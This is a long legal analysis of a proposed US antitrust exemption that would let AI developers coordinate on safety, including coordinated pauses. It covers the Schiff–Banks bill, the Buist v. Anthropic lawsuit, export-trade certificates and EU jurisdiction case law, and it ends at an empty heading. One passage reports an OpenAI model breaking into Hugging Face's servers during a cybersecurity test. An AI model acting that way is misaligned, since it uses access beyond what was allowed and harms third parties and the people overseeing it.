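# A US antitrust exemption for AI safety agreements and its limits under foreign competition law

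## The exemption AI companies want and the agreements it would cover

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, stops rival companies from agreeing not to compete. An exemption is a statutory rule that takes specified conduct outside US antitrust law. During 2026 several American developers of advanced AI pressed for one so that they could agree on safety measures and perhaps on how fast to build. The press often calls it an "antitrust waiver". It would bind only US enforcers and courts. Foreign competition authorities, including the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), enforce their own competition laws.

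### What antitrust law forbids between competitors

The central US provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output, are illegal "per se", which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the defendants cannot defend it by arguing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all bring cases, as can private parties, who collect three times their losses if they win.

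The words "benefits to competition" are a problem for safety work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would produce dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is bad for the public. One expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reads the case as arguably barring agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. AI developers who defended an agreement to hold back a dangerous model on safety grounds would be making a similar argument to the engineers'.

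### Four kinds of AI safety agreement

An AI safety agreement is an agreement between competing AI developers to reduce risk through terms on testing, information sharing, release conditions or pace of development. The legal danger of an agreement on testing is very different from that of an agreement on pace of development.

The mildest kind of agreement is to share information about incidents and threats. One current threat is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model to copy its abilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article by Schnabel and Crane, describes Chinese labs doing this to American models on an industrial scale. US companies could compare suspicious accounts, network origins and patterns of queries, much as banks share information about fraud, but mostly they don't. The head of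 the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The legal worry is that a channel for threat reports can also carry prices, customer lists or product plans. Companies can largely address this by controlling what is shared through the channel.

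In joint testing, developers probe each other's models or pool staff and computing power to build shared tests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) counts joint safety testing among the forms of cooperation that could reduce catastrophic risk but that companies may avoid for fear of antitrust scrutiny. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what it can do and may be able to guess its release date, both of which are highly sensitive commercial information. But joint testing does not itself commit any company to limit or delay sales.

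Rivals could also agree on common release conditions. They might agree that none of them will release a model until it has passed certain tests, or that each will at first offer it only to trusted partners. Schnabel and Crane give a realistic example. An executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before the release of new frontier models. Several companies might be willing to give the government longer, but each would fear falling behind competitors if it did so alone. An agreement would solve this problem. But according to Just Security, coordinated limits on release can look like an agreement to restrict output, and so may be a per se violation.

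The most restrictive kind is a coordinated pause, in which rivals stop or slow development or release on agreed conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An article in Lawfare identifies the coordinated pause as the sharpest form of the antitrust problem. A company that pauses alone breaks no antitrust rule but loses customers. A coordinated pause is meant to remove the risk of losing customers, which competition law is meant to preserve.

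### What the companies asked for

The request for an exemption grew out of events in the summer of 2026. In July, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the model's cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused the company's model training and said that developers might have to pace the technology, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

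Anthropic's chief executive went further in September with a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to its work, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, governments would seek terms with authoritarian states. He described some of the coordination in the second step as "legally challenging" and in need of government support. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", wording that a competition lawyer would have advised him to remove.

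He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026). Taken literally, a waiver for conversations would cover threat sharing and probably joint testing, but it would be hard to apply to a binding limit on the rate of progress, which the middle step of the plan requires. By October the request had apparently widened. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

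OpenAI took a different position. Altman welcomed a federal framework but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" before starting. This implies only that some useful work is lawful today, which few antitrust lawyers would dispute. He did not say that rivals could lawfully agree on a speed limit. Miller, a practising lawyer, likewise finds more room under existing law than the debate suggests in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

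Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), puts more emphasis on legislation. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but still wants to slow down, and he proposes a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. None of the five is explicitly an antitrust exemption. Companies would not need to agree with each other if Congress imposed a speed limit on every developer, but they would still need an exemption to carry out the pacing by agreement. His objection to the word "pause" makes little legal difference, because an agreement to slow down raises the same antitrust objection as an agreement to stop.

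### The bill in Congress

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), with a companion bill in the House. Its exemption would let companies exchange information and assistance about listed AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce those risks, if they first sent the DOJ a written notice naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. The listed risks include theft of models by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and dangerous self-improvement. All four kinds of AI safety agreement could therefore qualify, including the coordinated pause.

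*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), the announcement from Senator Jim Banks' office, is about Chinese espionage. It includes an endorsement from Google and does not mention coordinated delay. It also presents the bill's ban on price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts as a general guardrail, but in the bill the ban applies only to the part on sharing information. For coordinated delays, the bill guards against abuse by requiring that reducing the listed risks be the "exclusive purpose" of the agreement, with no more than an insubstantial part of it serving any other end.

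That condition is hard to meet. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. Even if it succeeds, the Attorney General can obtain an injunction by showing that the agreement is reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. The DOJ never approves the agreement. The companies file their notice and go ahead, and they learn whether they were exempt only if a court decides.

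Schnabel and Crane argue that legislation is needed because agency guidance binds neither private plaintiffs nor states, and the existing procedures for getting an agency's opinion on a planned agreement often take months. They point to cybersecurity, where the agencies issued a reassuring statement in 2014 and Congress still had to pass an information-sharing exemption in 2015. They are not neutral, since their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, gave the sponsors input on the bill. But their point about private plaintiffs is sound, and four had sued within weeks of the bill's introduction.

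The bill has not become law, and if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors must start again. Senators also tried a faster route through the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that they had earlier secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that bill. The fate of that provision is unclear, and a company would be unwise to rely on it.

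### The objections

Officials have been unenthusiastic about the request, and some have been scathing. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", from investors' slang for whatever keeps challengers away from an established company. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

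These critics mostly object to the slowdown. The administration has been friendlier to threat sharing, and in April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. An exemption limited to sharing information about foreign theft therefore has much better prospects than one for a coordinated pause.

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey, published on 17 November, opposed a statutory exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives lie elsewhere than in safety. The sample is small and the Chamber chose it, so the survey is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks. The worry that safety could be a pretext is still serious, because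 the companies best placed to write a safety standard would also gain most if newcomers could not meet it.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and they want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so subscribers get less for their money. They say this breaches section 1 of the Sherman Act, and they seek triple damages and an injunction.

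According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on what executives said openly, not on leaked emails or inside witnesses. The plaintiffs call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the acceptance. They also cite the request for an exemption as evidence, arguing that companies which ask for legal protection know they need it. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake.

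Whether this amounts to an agreement is debatable. A court will want to see some commitment, and applauding a rival's essay is not a promise to do what it proposes. A statement by Chris Lehane, who heads policy at OpenAI, is more awkward for the defendants. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had by then spent several weeks working together. The case looks weak if they were sharing information about threats or testing jointly, but it would look stronger if they were setting a shared timetable for releases. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

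### Customers outside the United States

The class in *Buist* is limited to the United States, but the companies also sell abroad. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all have paying customers in Europe and the United Kingdom, and businesses there build products on the same underlying models. In 2026, the US government was worried about two of Anthropic's models and put them under export controls for 18 days, which would have been pointless if nobody abroad was using them. China is a harder case because Chinese labs have resorted to deception to reach the American models. But if the four companies delayed their next models by six months, customers in Europe and Britain would wait as long as those in the United States.

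The Schiff–Banks bill would not affect the Munich subscriber's rights, because it defines "antitrust laws" by reference to American statutes. It would also allow the DOJ to use a company's notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Read literally, that limit would stop the DOJ from passing the notice to the European Commission, though the companies could send their own copy.

Congress might still choose a stronger form of exemption. Some older US exemption statutes let an agency issue a certificate, a written decision that a particular agreement qualifies. Four developers holding a certificate for a six-month coordinated pause would have far more certainty in the US than the current bill offers. But the certificate would also be a signed US government document describing in detail an agreement among competitors to withhold products from customers in the EU and the UK. It is unclear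 how much the certificate would help them if the European Commission or the CMA opened an investigation.

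## What a US certificate protects against

Congress has created an antitrust certificate for exporters, but not for AI safety agreements. The Export Trading Company Act of 1982 lets American competitors cooperate on foreign sales without fear of antitrust suits at home. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration runs the programme, and more than 2,000 companies have received certificates, according to the agency's *Export Trading Company*. *Export Trading Company* lists "teaming up to avoid rivalries in export markets" among the advantages, although those rivalries benefit foreign buyers.

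The Act is the closest working model for an AI certificate. It offers advance approval, near-total immunity from government suits and a limit on private damages, but only under US law.

### From application to certificate

The Commerce Department is the certifying agency, the US body authorized by statute to issue certificates. Under the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a company applies in writing to the Secretary of Commerce and describes its planned conduct, which must be limited to export trade. The International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act FAQ* says that counselling is free and there is no fee, but the application is detailed. The regulations, in the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act*, require the name and owner of each member, two years of domestic and export sales, and a description of each practice that needs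 protection. The applicant should also state any antitrust concern each practice raises. It must disclose any exchange of sensitive information between competing suppliers, even if it doesn't seek protection for that exchange.

Commerce has five working days to check that the application is complete. Within the next ten days it sends a notice to the Federal Register, and outsiders have 20 days from publication to comment. The Secretary must decide within 90 days, but this period pauses whenever the government asks for more information, and the applicant can agree to extend it by 30 days. An applicant with an urgent need can request a decision in 45 days, but the Secretary still cannot issue a certificate until 30 days after the notice appears. AI developers who discovered that a new model was dangerous and wanted to halt together that week would therefore have to do so without a certificate.

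The Secretary also needs the agreement of the Attorney General, who heads the DOJ. Commerce normally sends a draft certificate at least 30 days before the decision is due, and the Attorney General has until ten days before the deadline to object. Not objecting counts as agreement, so a certificate does not prove that the DOJ's antitrust lawyers studied the plan closely.

To get a certificate, the applicant must show that its conduct will:

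1. neither substantially reduce competition within the United States nor substantially restrain a competitor's exports;
2. not unreasonably raise, stabilise or depress US prices for the same class of goods or services;
3. not amount to unfair competition against others who export the same class of goods or services;
4. not include anything likely to bring the exports back into the United States for sale or use.

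These standards protect the US market and rival exporters. None of them protects a foreign customer who pays more or waits longer.

If the Secretary refuses a certificate, the applicant can ask for reconsideration and then go to court. Anyone else aggrieved by the decision also has 30 days to sue. Under a similar AI law, a start-up could ask a judge to cancel its larger rivals' certificate.

### The immunity and the suits that remain

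Once the Secretary issues the certificate, the U.S. Code bars criminal and civil cases under "the antitrust laws" over conduct that the certificate specifies, as long as the company keeps to its terms. The International Trade Administration's guidelines for applicants call this "virtual immunity" from federal and state government suits. Under one of the Code's exceptions, the Attorney General can still ask a court to stop conduct that threatens "clear and irreparable harm to the national interest".

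Private parties keep a weaker right to sue. Anyone the conduct has injured can argue that it fails the four standards, and can win an injunction, actual damages with interest, and legal costs, but not triple damages. The court starts by presuming that certified conduct meets the standards. The plaintiff must sue within two years of learning of the failure and within four years of the claim arising. A plaintiff who loses because the conduct did meet the standards must pay the defendant's legal costs.

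If the four developers in *Buist v. Anthropic* had held a certificate on the same terms for a joint slowdown, their subscribers could have claimed only their actual losses. The subscribers would also have had to overcome the presumption and would have risked paying the legal bills of four very large companies, so few lawyers would have taken the case on a contingency fee.

The certificate protects only conduct within its terms, and a certificate obtained by fraud is void from the start. The holder must promptly report relevant changes and file an annual report. If the Secretary or the Attorney General concludes that the conduct no longer meets the standards, the Secretary must revoke or narrow the certificate, usually one to three months after giving notice. These rules could be awkward for an AI safety agreement, whose terms might refer to computing thresholds or test scores that are out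 of date within a year. The companies could apply for an amendment, but Commerce would treat the request as a new application.

### "Antitrust laws" means American laws

How far the immunity reaches depends on how Congress defined "antitrust laws". The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Sec. 4021* (2020), has three parts. The first is "the antitrust laws, as such term is defined in section 12 of this title". Section 12, the opening section of the Clayton Act of 1914, lists federal statutes including the Sherman Act. The second part is the federal ban on unfair methods of competition, which the FTC enforces. The third is "any State antitrust or unfair competition law", where "State" means a US state such as California.

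The definition does not include foreign law, so a certificate does not stop the European Commission from fining the companies or stop a subscriber in Munich from suing them in a German court. A broader definition would not have changed this, because Congress cannot repeal German or EU law.

In its guidelines, the International Trade Administration reminds applicants that they must comply with other countries' competition laws, and adds: "The Certificate does not confer immunity from these foreign laws." The Department of Justice and the FTC state in their January 2017 guidelines on international enforcement that a certificate does not protect conduct from a foreign authority's investigation or enforcement, and that it is not an endorsement of, or even an opinion on, the legality of the conduct under foreign law. The companies therefore could not present it to the European Commission as the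 US government's view of what EU law allows. At most, it would show that the US government had found no substantial harm to competition in the United States, which the Commission would not be investigating.

An export certificate would protect a foreign developer only in American courts. Mistral, a French company, cannot apply for a certificate in its own name. It can join an American applicant's certificate as a member, but that would not protect it in French courts.

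### Other American routes

Exporters' certificates are not the only way to reduce antitrust risk in the United States. The table compares five alternatives.

| Instrument | Who grants the protection | What it covers | Foreign law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb-Pomerene Act (1918) | Nobody approves it in advance; an export association files papers with the FTC | Joint export sales of goods, but not services | US agencies say it gives no immunity abroad |
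| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts apply it; companies notify the DOJ and FTC to limit damages | Rule-of-reason treatment for joint research, production and standards bodies; actual damages only, after notice | No protection; foreign law matters only to which foreign companies qualify in production ventures |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Nobody; it applies automatically | Sharing cyber threat information, defences and related help | No protection; covers federal and state law only |
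| Defense Production Act voluntary agreement | A federal official sponsors it and the Attorney General must approve | A defence to antitrust suits over actions under the agreement | No protection; covers federal and state law only |
| Business review letter | The DOJ's Antitrust Division | A statement of whether the DOJ currently intends to sue; no immunity | No protection |

The Webb-Pomerene Act is of little use to AI developers because it covers only goods, and they mostly sell services. Few goods exporters use it either. The Department of Justice counted two associations that filed reports for 2015. European judges have refused to accept the Act as a defence under European competition law.

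The National Cooperative Research and Production Act suits joint testing better. It prevents courts from treating the ventures it covers as illegal per se, and companies that notify the agencies face actual damages instead of triple damages. But it is not a full exemption, because a court still applies the rule of reason and could refuse to weigh safety against lost competition. The Act also generally excludes agreements that restrict how participants market their own products, so it would not protect common release conditions or a coordinated pause.

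Threat sharing already has an antitrust exemption. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, private companies can exchange "a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure", and help each other deal with a cybersecurity threat, without violating the antitrust laws. The Code again defines those laws as federal antitrust law and any state antitrust law consistent with it. The exemption does not cover customer lists or future competitive plans, which would include release dates. It is also unclear how much of the distillation problem it covers. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, says the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need but should be updated to include distillation.

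This exemption may also expire soon. Congress enacted it for ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Lawmakers revived it on 12 November 2025, then let it lapse again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The next extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, runs out on 11 December 2026, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Banks and utilities want the protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked any long renewal that doesn't also restrict government pressure on speech. The exemption lapsed twice in five months despite support from both parties, so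 AI developers should plan for what happens to a multi-year agreement when its exemption expires.

A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act could offer the broadest protection, because in principle it can cover limits on domestic supply. Section 708 lets the government sponsor an agreement among competitors that serves the national defence. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An AI slowdown agreement would need a federal sponsor, and the administration is unlikely to act as one, since it called the exemption request "moat-digging".

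A business review letter requires no sponsor or new statute. The companies describe their plan, and the DOJ replies with its current enforcement intentions. The DOJ can change its position later, and such a letter would not have prevented the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing.

### Why the export model does not fit

AI developers could not simply apply for an export certificate, because an AI safety agreement would affect the US market. A certificate covers only export trade. The Act's definition of services includes "informational and any other data-based services", so a Claude subscription sold to a customer in Munich probably qualifies. But the International Trade Administration does not ordinarily treat production in the United States as export trade, even when the producer intends to export everything it makes. Training a model is the closest equivalent to production for an AI developer,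 so a coordinated pause in training would probably be ineligible. A coordinated delay in release might be eligible, but only for sales to foreign customers.

The requirement not to harm US competition is a larger obstacle. When competitors apply together, officials look for "spillover" from their export plans into the domestic market. They begin by treating the participants as if they had merged. In the guidelines' example of a harmless case, four participants have a combined 20% of a market of about 20 equal-sized firms. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are among the leading developers in a much more concentrated market. If they delayed their models in the US as well as abroad, the effect on American customers would be the agreement's main effect, not spillover.

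The developers would want to reply that the delay made a catastrophe less likely. The four standards don't allow this argument, just as the Supreme Court didn't allow the engineers' safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers*.

The release agreements most likely to qualify for a certificate are those that delay models abroad while the companies sell them normally in the United States. American customers would lose nothing, so a certificate might well be available. But foreign authorities would have strong reason to object, because American rivals would have agreed to withhold products only from customers abroad.

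Export certificates are politically easy because the customers who may lose out live in other countries. An AI certificate would require the US government to accept a loss to its own consumers for the sake of safety. Congress could copy most of the 1982 procedure, including the deadlines, the presumption of compliance and the power to revoke. But it would have to replace the four standards with a test that let the certifying agency weigh safety.

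### What publication reveals

The government publishes the Federal Register notice before it decides on the application. The notice names the applicant and every member and summarises the conduct. A 2025 application by Northwest Fruit Exporters listed 71 members and disclosed that one grower in Orondo, Washington, wanted to be covered for sweet cherries as well as apples, according to PolicyRisk's *Fruit Exporters Seek Updated Legal Shield for Overseas Sales*. Few competition officials abroad will have read that notice, but they would certainly read one saying that four leading AI developers planned to delay their next models by six months.

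They would have at least 30 days to do so before the Secretary could issue a certificate. The regulations invite comments from "interested parties", who need not be American, so a European business customer could object in Washington and complain to the European Commission in the same week. To be the first to tell the Commission about the agreement, the companies would have to contact it before filing. The Secretary later publishes a summary of any certificate issued, and anyone can inspect the full text.

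The supporting documents have more protection. US officials cannot release confidential business information that would harm the company that submitted it, except in listed circumstances such as a request from Congress, a court proceeding or the company's consent. The list does not include a request from a foreign competition authority. Commerce would normally need a confidentiality waiver, a company's consent to two authorities exchanging the information it gave them, to share such information with the Commission.

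But this secrecy rule applies only to US officials. The Commission and the CMA have their own powers to demand documents from companies, and could ask for the companies' copies of the application. Those copies would contain the applicants' own list of the antitrust concerns each practice raised.

A refused application carries a further risk because Commerce publishes a notice of the refusal. In the United States, a plaintiff cannot use the refusal or the reasons for it as evidence for a claim under "the antitrust laws". That phrase covers only American law, so the rule does not prevent a claimant from citing the refusal in a London or Munich court.

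Other instruments may also make the agreement public. The agencies publish notices of joint research ventures that seek a limit on their liability for damages. The Attorney General's finding on a Defense Production Act agreement appears in the Federal Register, and the DOJ publishes its business review letters. The cybersecurity exemption requires no public filing, but it covers only the sharing of threat information.

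It is unclear whether an export certificate notice has ever led a foreign authority to open a case. Authorities would hardly need a notice to learn of a slowdown that AI developers' chief executives discuss openly. The notice and certificate would matter more as evidence. The *Buist* plaintiffs have to piece together their alleged agreement from public statements, whereas a claimant in Munich who sued over a certified pause could start with a US government document that named the participants and stated what they had agreed to withhold.

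## When foreign law applies and why US approval is not a defence

If a Munich subscriber sued over a certified pause, the developers would probably object that EU law does not govern an agreement made in California and that the US government had approved it. European courts have rejected both kinds of argument for decades, in cases about wood pulp, platinum, computer chips and air cargo. Companies have occasionally succeeded by arguing instead that a government ordered them to do what they did.

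### Carrying out an agreement in Europe

The European Community, the EU's predecessor, bought most of its wood pulp from Canada, the United States, Sweden and Finland. In December 1984 the European Commission fined foreign producers after finding that they had coordinated the prices they announced to European customers each quarter. By the Commission's count, the coordination affected two-thirds of pulp shipments to the Community. The producers argued that international law did not let the Community regulate conduct abroad merely because that conduct had economic effects in Europe.

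The producers' challenge led to the Court of Justice's *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually known as *Wood Pulp*. The judges said that a breach of Article 85 of the treaty, now Article 101, has two parts, forming an agreement and implementing it. If the law's reach depended on where companies formed the agreement, they could escape it by meeting somewhere else. "The decisive factor is therefore the place where it is implemented", the judges wrote. The producers had implemented their agreement in the Community by selling there at coordinated prices, and it made no difference whether they used a local branch, subsidiary or agent.

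Under the implementation test, the European Court of Justice treated Wood Pulp as a case about conduct on Community territory, so it did not have to decide whether economic effects alone would have been enough for jurisdiction. In 1993 the court threw out most of the Commission's findings about pulp prices, but its ruling on jurisdiction still stands.

### Effects without a sale in Europe

Under an effects test, a state may apply its competition law to conduct abroad that has sufficient effects in its own market. EU courts use a "qualified" version, which requires the effects to be foreseeable, immediate and substantial.

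An early example is *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1999), a merger case decided by the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court. Two mining groups wanted to combine their platinum businesses in South Africa. The South African competition authority did not object, but the Commission blocked the deal. Gencor pointed out that western Europe accounted for only about a fifth of world platinum demand, while Japan accounted for about half. The court held that Europe's share was large enough, and that harm to other countries did not prevent the Community from protecting its own market.

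Gencor also argued that the effect was not immediate, because the Commission expected the merged company and its main rival to dominate the market only in the "medium term", once Russian stocks ran out. The judges disagreed because the merger would change the structure of the market immediately, even if customers did not suffer until later.

The Court of Justice first endorsed the effects test in 2017, in Intel's appeal against a fine for abusing its dominant position. Intel had made agreements in China with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, about chips sold outside the EU. EU law still applied because some of the finished computers would have been sold in Europe (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017). According to Bird & Bird's *CJEU mandates effects based assessment of loyalty rebates under Article 102 TFEU*, the judges looked at Intel's strategy as a whole and required only that its effects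 be probable. Advocate General Wahl, who advised the court, had recommended a different result. Bird & Bird found the court's reasoning surprisingly thin for such an important point.

On 26 February 2026, the Court of Justice confirmed that the qualified effects test also covers cartels. The Commission had fined a group of airlines €776 million for coordinating surcharges on air cargo. The airlines argued that they had not implemented the cartel in Europe, because they had sold almost all their cargo space on flights into Europe to customers outside it. The Court's *Airfreight cartel* (2026), a press release on the judgments, explains that the implementation test and the qualified effects test are alternatives, so the Commission can rely on effects alone. Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call* describes the standard for establishing jurisdiction as lower than the one for proving anticompetitive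 effects under Article 101.

### A pause agreed in California

Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI meet in San Francisco and agree to delay their next models by six months in every country.

The implementation test is hard to apply here because the pulp producers carried out their agreement by selling in Europe, whereas the developers would carry out theirs by withholding a product. The Commission could reasonably reply that the four companies would still be selling their older models to Europeans, and that the agreement determined which models were on offer, though a defence lawyer could contest this.

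The effects test alone would almost certainly give the European Commission jurisdiction over the pause. The effect is foreseeable because the companies know they have European customers. It is immediate, at least from the date when the first model would otherwise have gone on sale, and substantial because few companies make comparable models. The closest precedent is Intel's dealings with Lenovo, where the Commission found that Intel had paid Lenovo to postpone and then cancel laptops containing chips from Intel's rival AMD. As with the pause, the harm was that customers never got the chance to buy a product.

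A pause in training is slightly harder for the Commission to bring under EU law. European customers might notice nothing for a year, so the developers would argue that the effect was not immediate. Gencor tried a similar argument and lost, but its plan would have changed the market permanently, and a six-month pause might be different. Joint testing and threat sharing may have no substantial effect on European customers, as long as the companies don't use them to coordinate releases.

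Developers could try to avoid EU law by exempting Europe from the pause, but they would then be selling Europeans a model they considered too dangerous to sell in the United States.

Meeting either test gives the Commission the power to act, but it must still show that the agreement breaks Article 101. The UK and China have their own territorial rules, and neither country's rules depend on where the companies signed the agreement.

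### Why permission creates no conflict

Some of the American pulp producers belonged to the Pulp, Paper and Paperboard Export Association of the United States (KEA, after its former name). The Webb-Pomerene Act exempted such associations from US antitrust law, and the members argued that the Commission had interfered with an American policy of promoting exports by fining them.

The producers relied on a supposed rule of international law that when two states both have jurisdiction and their laws impose contradictory requirements on a company, each state must use its powers with moderation. The Court of Justice did not decide whether such a rule exists, but held that it would not have helped the producers because they faced no contradictory requirements. The Webb-Pomerene Act "merely exempts" export cartels from US antitrust law and does not require anyone to form one, so a producer could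 obey both legal systems by setting its own prices.

The judges added that the Commission had consulted the US authorities under a 1979 recommendation of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and that the US authorities had raised no objection about jurisdiction. Even an objection might not have protected the companies. Canadian producers argued that the fines breached comity, the practice by which one state's authorities consider another state's interests without being bound by them. The court treated this as the same challenge to jurisdiction and rejected it.

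This reasoning applies directly to an AI certificate, which would allow four developers to pause together but not require them to. Each could comply with both US and EU law by deciding alone when to release its models. The Schiff–Banks bill has the same weakness, since it offers a defence to companies that choose to coordinate.

A certificate differs from a general exemption because officials have examined the particular agreement, but *Gencor* makes it difficult for a developer to rely on that difference. In that case, the South African authority had examined the specific merger and found no problem under its own law. The Court of First Instance held that there was still no conflict, because the authority had not required the companies to merge.

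The South African government had also written to the Commission, asking it to postpone its decision to allow time for talks. The Commission prohibited the merger five days later. The judges noted that the letter expressed general preferences without showing how the decision would affect the country's vital interests. A US letter about a coordinated pause would need to be much more specific, perhaps by identifying a national security threat. Such a letter might persuade the Commission to wait, but the certificate would still not be an order.

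The Commission also would not have to accept the US government's findings about competition. In its 2022 judgment on SAS Cargo, one of the airlines in the air cargo case, the General Court held that no principle or convention of international law requires the Commission to take account of a foreign competition authority's assessment when deciding who is liable.

### Why the export association escaped

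The KEA members lost on jurisdiction. The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision only against the association itself, for reasons unrelated to its American exemption. KEA did not make, sell or distribute pulp. It mostly collected information about export markets, and its pulp group held meetings at which members could agree on prices. The Commission had treated KEA's price recommendations as a separate infringement, but the Court found that they could not be distinguished from the members' own pricing agreements and that KEA had played no separate role in carrying those agreements out.

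This offers an AI industry body little reassurance. A coordinated pause needs someone to check that every company has stopped, and a body that inspected training runs or reported violations would be doing much more than KEA did. EU law has also become stricter. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings and kept records for cartels, even though it did not compete in the markets concerned.

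### When an order is an excuse

Under the compulsion defence, which EU lawyers often call the "state coercion" defence, a company argues that it is not liable because a government required its conduct. In the leading case, *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative. The rules do not apply if national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or itself removes every possibility of competing, but they do apply if the law leaves some room for competition and the companies then restrict it further.

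The Court of Justice's 2003 judgment in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (*CIF*) shows how much freedom a national law can leave companies before they can no longer use it as a defence. A 1923 Italian decree had created a consortium of match manufacturers, and membership was compulsory for most of its history. A ministry fixed the price of matches, and a committee divided production among the manufacturers. But after a German match maker complained that it was struggling to sell in Italy, the Italian competition authority found that the consortium had restricted competition further than the law demanded.

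The Court of Justice left the final assessment to an Italian court, but it was sceptical of the manufacturers' defence. Fixed prices still left room for other kinds of competition. The law required the committee to allocate production but did not specify how. Four of the committee's five members represented manufacturers, and they could outvote the official who chaired it. The manufacturers also swapped quotas among themselves, which no law required.

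The legal consequences depend on what the national law did:

- If it required the conduct, the authority cannot punish the companies for what they did in the past. The law also protects them against claims by other businesses.
- If it only encouraged the conduct or made it easier, the companies remain liable, though the authority should take the law into account when it sets the fine.
- Once an authority has made a final decision refusing to apply the national law, the companies can no longer rely on that law for their future conduct.

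A certificate belongs in the middle category at best. In the air cargo case, the Commission reduced every airline's fine by 15% because the regulatory environment had encouraged coordination on prices. A certificate might earn a developer a similar reduction, but that is hardly a reason to sign the agreement.

### Orders from a government outside the EU

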